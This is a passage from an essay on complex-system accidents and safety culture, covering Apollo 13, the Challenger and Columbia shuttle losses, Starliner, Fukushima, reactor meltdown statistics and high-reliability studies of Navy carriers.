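Lovell discovered the leak when he looked out of a window, thirteen or fourteen minutes after the bang, and saw gas streaming into space. In *Houston, We've Had a Problem*, he recalls the crew's "slow conclusion" that they had lost their normal supplies of electricity, light and water. The operators at Three Mile Island could not see the reactor, and took more than two hours to find their leak.

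### The lunar module as a lifeboat

The command module still had its re-entry batteries and a little oxygen, but it needed both for the end of the journey. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board, only the lunar module had enough power and oxygen to bring the crew home, so the crew moved into it. A course change 25 hours before the explosion had taken the spacecraft off a route that would have brought it round the Moon and back to Earth without another engine burn. The crew used the lunar module's engine to put it back on a path to Earth.

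NASA had thought about using a lunar module as a lifeboat, but nobody had designed it to keep three men alive for the four days the crew needed. According to Universe Today's *13 MORE Things That Saved Apollo 13, part 5*, its canisters for removing carbon dioxide from the air were enough for two men for two days. The command module had plenty of spare canisters, but they were square and the lunar module took round ones. Engineers on the ground worked out how to connect them with hoses, plastic bags, cardboard and tape, and the crew built the device from instructions read over the radio.

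Perrow argued that in a tightly coupled system the designers must provide any substitutes beforehand. On Apollo 13 people found substitutes on the spot, so the mission had more slack than his theory suggests. Some of this was luck. The crew had already run the fans in the faulty tank several times without starting a fire, and the tank failed on the way out, when the lunar module was still attached and had all its supplies. If it had failed after the landing, once the crew had used up and discarded the lunar module, they would have had no lifeboat.

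### Challenger and the O-rings

The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket.

Two thin rubber loops, called O-rings, sealed each joint. When the booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the casing and widened the gap the rings had to fill. A ring had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, or hot gas would get past and burn it. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and the air temperature at launch was about 36 °F, roughly 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Gas burned through the joint, and the flame reached the shuttle's external fuel tank.

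Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. The original design didn't allow for any damage. NASA decided in 1982 that it could not rely on the second ring as a backup, but kept flying. In 1985, after worse damage, it placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for each flight that followed. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did not see at first that the joint was faulty, did not fix it once they knew, and finally treated it as "an acceptable flight risk". NASA also played down the problem in briefings to its own management as the damage grew worse.

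Some engineers objected well before the accident. On 31 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol sent a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering. In it, he called the company's position on the joint "mistakenly accepted" and warned that the shuttle could be lost with everyone aboard.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 °F, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA's booster managers challenged them. A senior Thiokol executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice although its engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the original advice or the recent problems with the O-rings.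 It thought they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

The engineers had a stronger case than they presented that night. They discussed only the flights with damaged rings, and one of those had taken place in warm weather, which seemed to show that cold was not the cause. The Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage. It found that all four flights with joints at 63 °F or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. NASA already had the data in its files, so this calculation was possible before the launch.

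### Columbia and the foam

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam came off the external tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, after 16 days in orbit, hot gas entered the wing through the hole, the shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

The foam weighed less than two pounds, and many engineers doubted that it could have broken the wing's hard carbon panels. The investigators fired a similar piece at a real panel at more than 500 miles an hour, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

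NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) says that foam may have come off on every mission. Foam from the left bipod ramp, the foam that hit Columbia on its last flight, had come off on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Some came off two flights before that, and a piece dented one of the boosters. NASA told engineers to investigate but kept flying.

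According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, NASA did not fully understand why the foam came off and had no approved way to inspect it on the tank without damaging it. The board found no sign that workers had applied the foam negligently. In its chapter on NASA's organisation, the board described a "pattern of acceptance" in which NASA tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification.

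People at NASA took comfort from the flights that had come home safely, but these were weak evidence that losing foam was safe. The investigators knew of six earlier flights that had lost foam from the bipod ramp. If each such loss had a 1 in 5 chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance that all six flights would return safely would still have been about 26 percent. With the usual 95 percent confidence, six safe returns only show that the chance of losing the shuttle each time was below about 39 percent.

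NASA also had time to respond to the damage to Columbia. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and tried to get pictures of the wing from military satellites or telescopes, but the mission's managers did not pursue the requests. They relied partly on a computer model that Boeing engineers had never tested against foam anywhere near that size. The board later concluded that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle, Atlantis, on a difficult and dangerous rescue if it had understood the damage early enough. Apollo 13's controllers had found a way to use a craft built for something else because they knew they had an emergency, whereas Columbia's managers thought they had a maintenance problem.

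### How deviations became acceptable

The Rogers report gave many readers the impression that managers had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, which had led them to accept the danger one step at a time. She called this the "normalization of deviance", meaning that people come to treat as normal what their own standards had originally ruled out.

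She found the same sequence repeated from flight to flight. Engineers discovered damage that the design hadn't predicted and recorded it as a possible danger. They analysed it, for example by estimating how far the gas could burn into a ring before the ring sealed the gap, and concluded that a margin of safety remained. NASA then formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and came back. When engineers found more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and no longer with the original design, which allowed none.

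Vaughan adds two conditions that kept this going. Everyone at NASA and Thiokol had absorbed the pressure to hold down costs and meet schedules, so nobody had to order them to take risks. Reports also became shorter as they moved up the organisation, and the doubts in them were left out. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", and it explains how senior officials could know so little about the O-rings even though nobody had set out to hide the problem.

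Boisjoly's memo complicates Vaughan's account, because it shows that at least one engineer had stopped accepting the damage six months before the accident. Vaughan can reply that Thiokol's engineers had gone on approving launches, and that on the last evening they lacked the figures that NASA's culture led people to expect from anyone who wanted to stop a launch. That explains why the objection failed, but not why the engineers' bosses overruled them. In the second edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow complained that Vaughan had attributed to culture what she should have attributed to power. The executive's instruction to Lund to think like a manager is good evidence for Perrow's view.

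Columbia is better evidence for Vaughan. After Challenger, NASA reorganised its safety programme, redesigned the joint and replaced many of the managers, yet it accepted foam loss in much the same way. If a few reckless managers had caused the Challenger accident, the pattern should not have returned with different people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two histories and used Vaughan's phrase in the heading.

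As with Three Mile Island, hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for shuttle parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Very few of them led to an accident. NASA would never have flown the shuttle if it had grounded it for each one, so its acceptance of known deviations cannot by itself explain the losses. Challenger's O-rings differed from most of these cases because the damage was getting worse, the joint had no reliable backup, and the engineers who knew it best opposed the launch. Before Columbia's last launch, nobody objected as strongly to flying with the foam problem.

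### Whether the shuttle losses were normal accidents

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) lists both shuttle losses among normal accidents, his term for accidents to which any complex, tightly coupled system is inherently vulnerable. Perrow, however, attributed the Challenger accident to management, because managers had overruled engineers who warned of the failure.

Perrow is right by his own definition of a normal accident, which requires an unforeseen interaction. Challenger and Columbia both look like component failure accidents. On Challenger, a seal failed, gas escaped through the joint, and the flame destroyed the tank, in the order that Boisjoly would have expected. Columbia is slightly less clear, because few people at NASA believed that foam could break a carbon panel. But the rule against shedding debris existed because designers knew it could damage the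 shuttle, and the rest of the accident followed in a simple sequence.

The shuttle was tightly coupled during launch. Nobody could shut down the solid-fuel boosters once they were burning, and the crew had no way to escape. Tight coupling explains why a failed seal killed seven people, but not why NASA launched with seals it knew were failing.

The right remedy depends on whether the shuttle losses were system accidents. If they were, better management would not have helped much, and NASA needed to redesign the shuttle or stop flying it. If Perrow was right that Challenger was not a system accident, NASA could have saved the crew by waiting for a warmer day. The badly designed joint might still have killed a later crew, but NASA had engineers who were already trying to fix it.

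### Feynman's two estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, set out his own conclusions in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. He had asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

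Feynman was just as scathing about how NASA had talked itself into accepting the O-rings. On one flight, gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. He replied that engineers use the term for a structure that can carry several times its expected load without damage. A bridge that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

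The shuttle made 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost the shuttle on two of them, or about 1 in 68. With so few losses, the true average risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 is inside that range. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights is about 39 percent if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated.

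In 2011 NASA's safety analysts used what they had learned since the early flights to estimate that the risk of losing the shuttle had been roughly 1 in 10 on each of them, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. If the risk was 1 in 10 on each of the 24 flights before Challenger, the chance that all of them would return was only about 8 percent. So either NASA was very lucky or the 2011 estimate is somewhat too high. Even so, it suggests that the engineers Feynman spoke to were optimistic about the shuttle as it was then.

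These figures support the earlier advice to be suspicious of very low risk estimates for new, complex systems. But they weaken the claim that nobody can know the accident rate in advance. Feynman noted that about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and thought that with great care engineers might bring this down to about 1 in 100. He got close to the shuttle's actual record by looking at how often similar rockets had failed, without listing every way the shuttle could fail.

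### Starliner, 2024

NASA recently published an account of a third crewed spacecraft that flew with a known fault, Boeing's Starliner. It took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024 on its first flight with a crew. During the approach, five of its thrusters failed and it was temporarily unable to fully control its movement. The crew and controllers got four thrusters working again and docked. Wilmore and Williams had expected to stay one or two weeks, but came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX spacecraft.

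NASA (2026) classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The category covers the shuttle disasters but also any accident that costs more than $2 million, so the label is less dramatic than it sounds. The investigators blamed a combination of hardware failures, inadequate testing, leadership mistakes and cultural problems.

Thrusters had already failed on both of Starliner's earlier test flights, which carried no crew. Even before the first of those flights, in 2019, tests had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that inquiries into the two earlier flights had often stopped short of the real cause and ended with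 a fix or with the problem being accepted as an "unexplained anomaly". Accepting known problems in this way closely resembles what Vaughan described.

There was also pressure to fly, as there had been with the shuttles. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, Starliner was within six months of a planned launch date. NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, and according to the report, this goal led it to accept more risk. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) compares the schedule pressure with that before both shuttle losses. Roberto (2026), a management scholar who co-wrote a study of the Columbia disaster, thought that many of the same problems had returned.

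During the mission, some staff felt that NASA had to prove Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had said much the same about the night before Challenger's launch. Interviewees described shouting in the Starliner meetings, and one compared arguing against the majority to "pushing a rock uphill".

Perrow's theory also explains part of the Starliner case. According to the investigators, the thrusters most likely failed because of a combination of partly vaporised oxidiser, Teflon parts that swelled into the valves and restricted the flow, and frequent firings commanded by the guidance system. SpaceQ also lists a design flaw, present since early development, that left the propulsion system with fewer backups than the rules required for leaving orbit. NASA had knowingly accepted the thruster problem, but nobody noticed this flaw until shortly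 before the crewed launch.

Unlike those who doubted Challenger's launch, Starliner's doubters had about three months to make their case while the astronauts waited safely on the station. NASA eventually decided to bring the spacecraft back empty, and it landed in New Mexico in September 2024. On the way down, a thruster in the crew module failed, leaving only one to control the craft in that direction. According to the investigators, anyone aboard would have died if that one had failed too.

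## Fukushima and the record of reactor meltdowns

Feynman estimated the shuttle's failure rate from how often similar rockets had failed, and came close to its real record. Reactors allow the same check with more data. By the end of 2021 the world's power reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 19,000 years, and a handful of their cores had melted. Three of them melted within days of each other at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's north-east coast, in March 2011.

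### The earthquake and the wave

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran Fukushima Daiichi, which had six boiling-water reactors. This type of reactor boils water in the core and sends the steam straight to the turbine. The sequence and times below come from *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

On 11 March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and the other three were out of service for refuelling and maintenance. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore at 14:46. Sensors detected the shaking and the running reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut all power from the grid, and emergency diesel generators started in all six units. So far the plant had responded as its designers intended. But the fuel went on producing decay heat, as it had at Three Mile Island, and most of the cooling systems depended on electricity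 for power or control.

The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake. It was 4 to 5 metres high, and the sea walls, built for 5.5 metres, held it back. About ten minutes later, a wave reached 14 to 15 metres. It wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied seawater to cool the plant, including most of its emergency generators, and flooded the buildings behind them. Only one of the 13 generators kept supplying power. It was at Unit 6, on higher ground, and was air-cooled, so it didn't need the seawater pumps.

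Each unit also had batteries, which the plant's designers had counted on to last eight hours. Water reached the batteries or their connections in Units 1, 2 and 4, and power there faded within about 15 minutes. The operators of Units 1 and 2 could no longer read the pressure or the water level in their reactors. They had no procedure for losing the generators and the batteries together.

Unit 1 was in the most trouble. It had a cooling system, the isolation condenser, that took steam from the reactor, condensed it in pipes running through a tank of cold water, and let the water flow back by gravity. The system worked without pumps as long as its valves were open. Just before the wave came, the operators had closed some of the valves because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed. At 18:18 a few indicator lamps came back on and showed the valves closed, which meant that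 Unit 1 had been without cooling since before the flood. The operators tried to open the valves, but the condenser still didn't work. Other valves, inside the containment vessel, had apparently closed by themselves, as they were designed to do if the control power failed.

The operators feared the same at Unit 2 and took about 11 hours to confirm that its cooling system was still running. Fire engines began pumping fresh water into Unit 1 at 04:00 the next morning, far too late to save the core. Cooling later failed at Units 2 and 3, and their cores melted too. All three containment vessels leaked, and hydrogen exploded in the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4.

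More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and many still could not return in 2015. The earthquake and tsunami themselves killed more than 15,000.

### Thirteen generators and one flood

Fukushima is the standard example of a common-cause failure. With the two pumps described earlier, a flood that disabled both on 1 occasion in 10,000 made a joint failure about a hundred times more likely. The effect is larger with more backups. Thirteen independent generators would essentially never all fail at once, but if the same flood can reach them all, they still fail together on 1 occasion in 10,000, and the last eleven add almost no protection.

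Backups are less likely to fail together if they differ from one another and are kept apart. TEPCO had partly done this. Three of the 13 generators were air-cooled, and the flood seems to have left all three intact. But the switchgear for two of them was in a basement, where the water ruined it. The third, at Unit 6, kept working, and staff used it to save Unit 5 as well. They brought the electricity across on one of the power lines that TEPCO had installed between neighbouring pairs of units nearly ten years earlier. This took more than 16 hours, but they had enough time because Unit 5 had been out of service and its fuel was producing less heat.

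The engineers had relied on defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, each of which should stop an accident if the one before it fails. The IAEA found that the flood caused common-cause failures in the first three layers at once: the equipment for normal operation, the equipment for recovering from a disturbance, and the safety systems for handling an accident.

### Perrow's changing verdict

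Three weeks after the earthquake, Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, blamed mostly ordinary failings. He listed the vulnerable generators and the decision to put six reactors on one site, where a "common mode" failure could affect them all. He also listed a long series of warnings. A member of the Japanese parliament had raised the tsunami danger with TEPCO at least 20 times in 2003, and a seismologist had resigned from a nuclear safety board in 2006 because it paid too little attention to earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow used Three Mile Island as his example of a "normal" accident in the article.

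That November, however, Perrow (2011) wrote in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that normal accidents will inevitably occur in complex, tightly coupled systems and produce "the kind of unpredictable, cascading disaster seen at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station". In an abridged version, he also called the disaster commonplace and "prosaic", and wrote at length about weak regulators. A reader could easily have concluded that he considered Fukushima a normal accident.

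In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because in a normal accident everyone tries hard to be safe. TEPCO had just admitted that it had ignored warnings and trained its workers poorly. Perrow concluded that the Fukushima disaster was "aided by complexity and coupling but not caused by it".

Perrow's final verdict, that Fukushima was not a system accident, is right by his own definition. A system accident requires several failures that interact in a way nobody foresaw. At Fukushima, one outside shock disabled the pumps, generators and batteries, and the cores then overheated as any reactor engineer would have expected. Risk studies had warned about a long loss of all power since the 1980s. Tsuneo Futami, who ran the plant in the late 1990s, said that "the thought of a tsunami never crossed my mind", and Japanese scientists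 had not considered a magnitude 9.0 earthquake credible off that coast. But TEPCO had made a trial calculation, using a newer model of where earthquakes might strike, that produced flood levels similar to those of March 2011. It was still studying the result when the tsunami hit and had not built any defenses in response.

The isolation condenser at Unit 1 is the best evidence that Fukushima was a normal accident. It was the only cooling system that could have worked without pumps, but valves that closed to protect the plant cut it off, and the operators couldn't tell. This is the interactive complexity Perrow described, and the operators probably lost hours because of it. The closed valves mattered only because the flood had already knocked out the power. The earthquake and tsunami also affected four other nuclear plants on the same coast, to different degrees, and all their running reactors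 shut down safely.

In April 2011, Perrow proposed supplementing "probabilistic" thinking with "possibilistic" thinking, a term he took from the sociologist Lee Clarke. He wanted planners to ask what the worst case would be, even if nothing like it had ever happened. This would have been good advice at Fukushima, where protecting the generators would have been cheap. It is harder to apply as a general rule, because planners can always imagine a bigger wave and can't decide how high to build the wall from the worst case alone.

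### How engineers estimate the risk of a melt

Engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a fire or the loss of grid power, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw a tree of what could follow, which branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. They work out the chance that each system fails from the failure rates of its parts and the likely mistakes of its operators. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the chances along one path through the tree gives the frequency of that accident sequence. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end with badly damaged fuel gives the plant's core-damage frequency.

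Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years, both its generators then fail 1 time in 10,000, and 1 time in 10 the staff cannot restore power before the batteries run out. Multiplying these figures gives one core-damage accident in 2 million years. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years a tsunami follows an earthquake and disables the grid, the generators and the batteries together. Core-damage accidents would then happen once in 1,000 years, 2,000 times as often as first calculated, even though every number in the first calculation was correct.

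The method can account for a common cause only if analysts include it. American analysts have done so since the Rasmussen study of 1975. At Fukushima, according to the IAEA, the safety analyses had missed the plant's vulnerability to flooding.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, critics complained that risk assessments had put the chance of a meltdown far too low and had failed to predict what happened in Japan. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), at the US nuclear regulator, replied in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that such assessments "do not make predictions". They compare the assessments to calculating the odds for two dice, where seven is the most likely total but rolling a two doesn't refute the calculation. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats one accident as a refutation, but repeated twos would be a good reason to suspect the dice. With thousands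 of reactor-years on record, it is possible to check whether meltdowns have been more common than the assessments imply.

### Counting the melts

Siu and colleagues collected recent assessments for 61 American reactors, which estimated core-damage frequencies from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. The Rasmussen study, which Perrow remembered as finding core melts virtually impossible, had also put the figure at 1 in 20,000, according to the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE. At that rate, with some 500 reactor-years of experience in 1979, there was only about a 2.5 percent chance that a core would have melted by the time of Three Mile Island.

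Other researchers skipped the trees and divided the number of melts by the number of reactor-years. Siu and colleagues list several of these estimates, including two by Cochran and one each by Kaiser and by Lelieveld and colleagues. Rose and Sweeting (2016) made another, and the newest count, with data to the end of 2021, is in Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*

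| Estimate | Accidents counted | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011) | 11, including early and experimental reactors, with Fukushima as three | 1 in 1,300 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 with core damage, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 1,900 |
| Cochran (2012) | 6, with Fukushima as three | 1 in 2,600 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Past core melts | 1 in 3,700 |
| Kaiser (2012) | 3, with Fukushima as one | 1 in 5,000 |
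| Lelieveld and colleagues (2012) | 4, with Fukushima as three and without Three Mile Island | 1 in 5,000 |

All of these rates are at least four times as high as the typical American assessment. They differ mainly because they are based on different sets of accidents. Some include slight damage at experimental reactors in the 1950s and 1960s, while Lelieveld and colleagues counted only accidents in the worst category of the international severity scale. WISE cites about 20 melts, including those in military reactors.

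Fukushima is the hardest case to count. An estimate of how many cores will melt should include all three of its melts, but they had one cause, and treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Cochran's 2011 paper also gave a rate for boiling-water reactors with Fukushima's general type of containment, three melts in 1,900 reactor-years, or about one per 630 reactor-years. That rate rests entirely on one tsunami, and nobody would have singled out this group of reactors if the wave had hit a different plant.

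Siu and colleagues object to all such counts because the counts treat reactors as interchangeable. A plant on a high riverbank in Illinois does not share Fukushima's tsunami risk, and owners have improved their plants since 1979. These differences are a good reason not to apply the world average to any particular plant, but they are a weaker defence of the assessments. Dividing the number of meltdowns by reactor-years gives a fair estimate of the average risk even if the reactors differ, so if the assessments are right for each plant, their average should roughly match the record.

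The American record is consistent with a meltdown risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Ordinary water-cooled reactors in the United States have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At that risk, the chance of at least one meltdown would have been about 17 percent, so one is not very surprising. Siu and colleagues calculate that the American record fits any rate between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year.

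The world record fits less well. Cochran's later list has four separate accidents in 15,400 reactor-years: Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, one would expect fewer than one accident, and the chance of four or more would be under 1 percent. Without Fermi 1, an experimental design, three accidents remain, and the chance of three or more is about 4 percent. So the world's reactors have very probably been more dangerous, on average and over their whole history, than American analysts now believe American reactors to be. This is consistent with the estimates by Siu and colleagues, which cover only today's American plants.

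Perrow thought this arithmetic was of little use, and agreed with his colleague John Downer that the data on nuclear plants are so few as to be "statistically meaningless". That goes too far, because although four accidents are too few to distinguish a risk of 1 in 3,000 from 1 in 5,000, they are enough to rule out an average of 1 in a million.

### Whether reactors have become safer

If the industry learns from its accidents, the historical average overstates the present risk. Visualizing Energy calculates that average as 1 in 1,900 but argues that the risk today is significantly lower.

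Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette studied a much larger set of more than 200 accidents, most of them far less severe than a meltdown. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, their summary for Scientists for Global Responsibility, reports that events costing more than $20 million became substantially less frequent per reactor after Chernobyl, and that the rate has stayed about the same since. But the worst accidents may not have become rarer to the same extent. According to ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, the team still thought disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima would more likely than not occur once or twice a century.

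Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. The IAEA publishes no such list, so they relied on ones compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and by Sovacool. It is odd that outsiders must turn to a newspaper for the accident record of such a closely regulated industry, and this makes every claim about a trend less certain.

Three of the four accidents on Cochran's later list had happened by April 1986, when the industry had accumulated only about 4,000 of the 19,000 reactor-years it reached by 2021. If the risk per reactor-year had been constant, the chance of at least three happening that early would have been about 3 percent. This rough check suggests that core melts have become rarer, but it overstates the evidence because drawing the dividing line just after Chernobyl makes the early period look as bad as possible.

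### How long "eventually" is

Scharre writes that failures in complex systems may not be likely, but that "over a long enough time horizon they are inevitable". By the cumulative-risk formula, this is true of reactors at any constant risk above zero. What matters is the length of the horizon. With about 450 reactors in operation, the rates above give very different answers:

| Yearly risk per reactor | Average time between melts worldwide | Chance of ten years without a melt |
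|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,900 | 4 years | 9 percent |
| 1 in 3,700 | 8 years | 30 percent |
| 1 in 20,000 | 44 years | 80 percent |
| 1 in 1.6 million | 3,600 years | 99.7 percent |

The last row is the figure that the French manufacturer Areva gave for its EPR reactor, as reported in WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. Even if every reactor in the world were an EPR, confirming that figure with 95 percent confidence would take more than 10,000 years without a meltdown. The figure may be correct, but in practice it depends on the analysts' list of what can go wrong, and the analysts at Fukushima did not include the flood in their list.

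Rose and Sweeting expected that more than one meltdown could occur worldwide within a decade. No power reactor melted down in the ten years after Fukushima. At their rate, there was a 30 percent chance of such a decade, so it is only weak evidence against their estimate. The decade is somewhat harder to reconcile with a risk of 1 in 1,900, which again suggests that the older accidents make the present risk look higher than it is. A present risk between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 20,000 would fit most of the evidence. In that range, the meltdown expected "eventually" would come within most people's lifetimes.

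The record is a poor test of Perrow's explanation, however, because it includes meltdowns from every cause. Of the three most famous accidents, Perrow accepted only Three Mile Island as a normal accident, and Hopkins makes a good case that even that was not one. If most meltdowns come from ignored warnings and badly placed generators, the industry could make them much rarer without making reactors simpler or more loosely coupled.

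## Aircraft carriers and airliners: evidence that accidents can be avoided

Perrow built his theory by studying accidents. In the 1980s, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked instead for organisations that ran dangerous technology and almost never had accidents. They chose American air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid, and flight operations on the US Navy's aircraft carriers. High-reliability theory grew out of these studies, and the carriers became its best-known example. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes what the three researchers saw aboard.

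### The flight deck

A carrier launches and lands jets on a short deck crowded with fuel, running engines and live bombs. Rochlin and colleagues followed two ships, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. They watched the crews work and talked to people of every rank. One of the researchers tried parking aircraft on the scale model the crew uses for planning, and jammed the deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push a jet overboard.

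Officers from different units planned the next day's flying by arguing in person and over the phone, not through the rigid hierarchy the researchers had expected. A superior settled things by order only when the officers got stuck. On the deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor had a duty to stop flight operations if he saw a danger. His superiors did not punish him if he was wrong, and often praised him publicly if he was right. Perrow doubted that any organisation could combine centralised and decentralised control. The carrier crews came close by switching between the two, and many officers changed roles several times a day.

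The crew also checked one another constantly. A jet lands by hooking a cable stretched across the deck, and machines below the deck, called arresting-gear engines, brake the cable. The crew sets each of the four engines by hand for the weight of every arriving aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can tear out the aircraft's hook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams work the engines in separate compartments, so a single failure could affect all four only if it started in the control tower, which has further checks of its own. As many as a dozen people listen in while the teams call out the settings. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners hardly followed the chatter, yet reacted almost instantly when something sounded wrong.

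Training was constant because the crew kept changing. Nearly all of the sailors left within about 40 months, and half of the officers left each year. Almost everyone aboard was learning one job while teaching another. Rochlin and colleagues thought this turnover made the ships safer, since new officers questioned old habits and long-serving petty officers defended them. Newcomers might have helped at NASA, where people got used to damaged O-rings. But the Berkeley group also considered the electricity grid and air traffic control highly reliable, and both relied on stable teams and long experience. High turnover may be something the Navy copes with well rather than a cause of its success.

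### How safe the carriers were

The Enterprise had its 250,000th landing of this kind in April 1987, by which time its crews had set the engines about a million times. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced petty officers guessed that six or seven errors this serious had happened across the whole fleet in 20 years, and from this Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million settings.

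Each landing needs four settings, so the estimate comes to about one serious error in 250,000 landings. That is impressive for tired young people working by hand on a moving ship, but it is more than 20 times the current rate of fatal airliner accidents from all causes, and it covers only one kind of mistake. Dulac, Marais and Leveson write in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that carrier landings have a high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities.

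The figure also depends on people's memories. The Navy didn't record wrong settings that somebody caught in time, so nobody could count how often the checks had saved an aircraft. Later accounts of high-reliability theory stress reporting every error and near miss, but the theory's model organisation left some of them unrecorded.

Dulac and colleagues object to the definition of a high-reliability organisation. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. But a plant that could explode at any second has 86,400 chances a day, so it could explode once every day and still qualify. Dulac and colleagues prefer to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period.

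They also deny that the carriers contradict Perrow. A flight deck is crowded, but people can see most of what is happening on it. Two of the Berkeley researchers wrote in 1991 that the organisations they studied knew "almost everything technical" about their work, and work that people understand so well is not interactively complex. The studies also took place in peacetime, when a carrier had slack because it could delay or divert aircraft. Air traffic control is an even weaker counterexample, since its separation rules give controllers time to correct a mistake.

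This criticism seems right about air traffic control but a little unfair to the carriers. Rochlin and colleagues doubted that any one person in the Navy knew all the tasks needed to fly from a carrier. They also found that the ships carried more aircraft than was safest, because they needed that many to fight effectively. The carriers are decent evidence that good organisation makes dangerous work safer, but that evidence applies poorly to reactors, where the trouble is that nobody can see the leak.

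The studies also covered only part of what each ship does. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, notes that flight operations do not necessarily represent a whole carrier, which must also navigate, handle weapons and house six thousand people. The Enterprise ran onto Bishop Rock, off San Diego, while the Berkeley group was studying carriers. Rochlin and colleagues suspected that an unusually demanding exercise was partly to blame. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding as a sign of how combat affects reliability, but the ship was not in combat at the time.

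### The USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker, the Alnic MC, while overtaking it in the busy Singapore Strait. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, analysed the accident in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The magazine PassageMaker reprinted the report's 27 findings.

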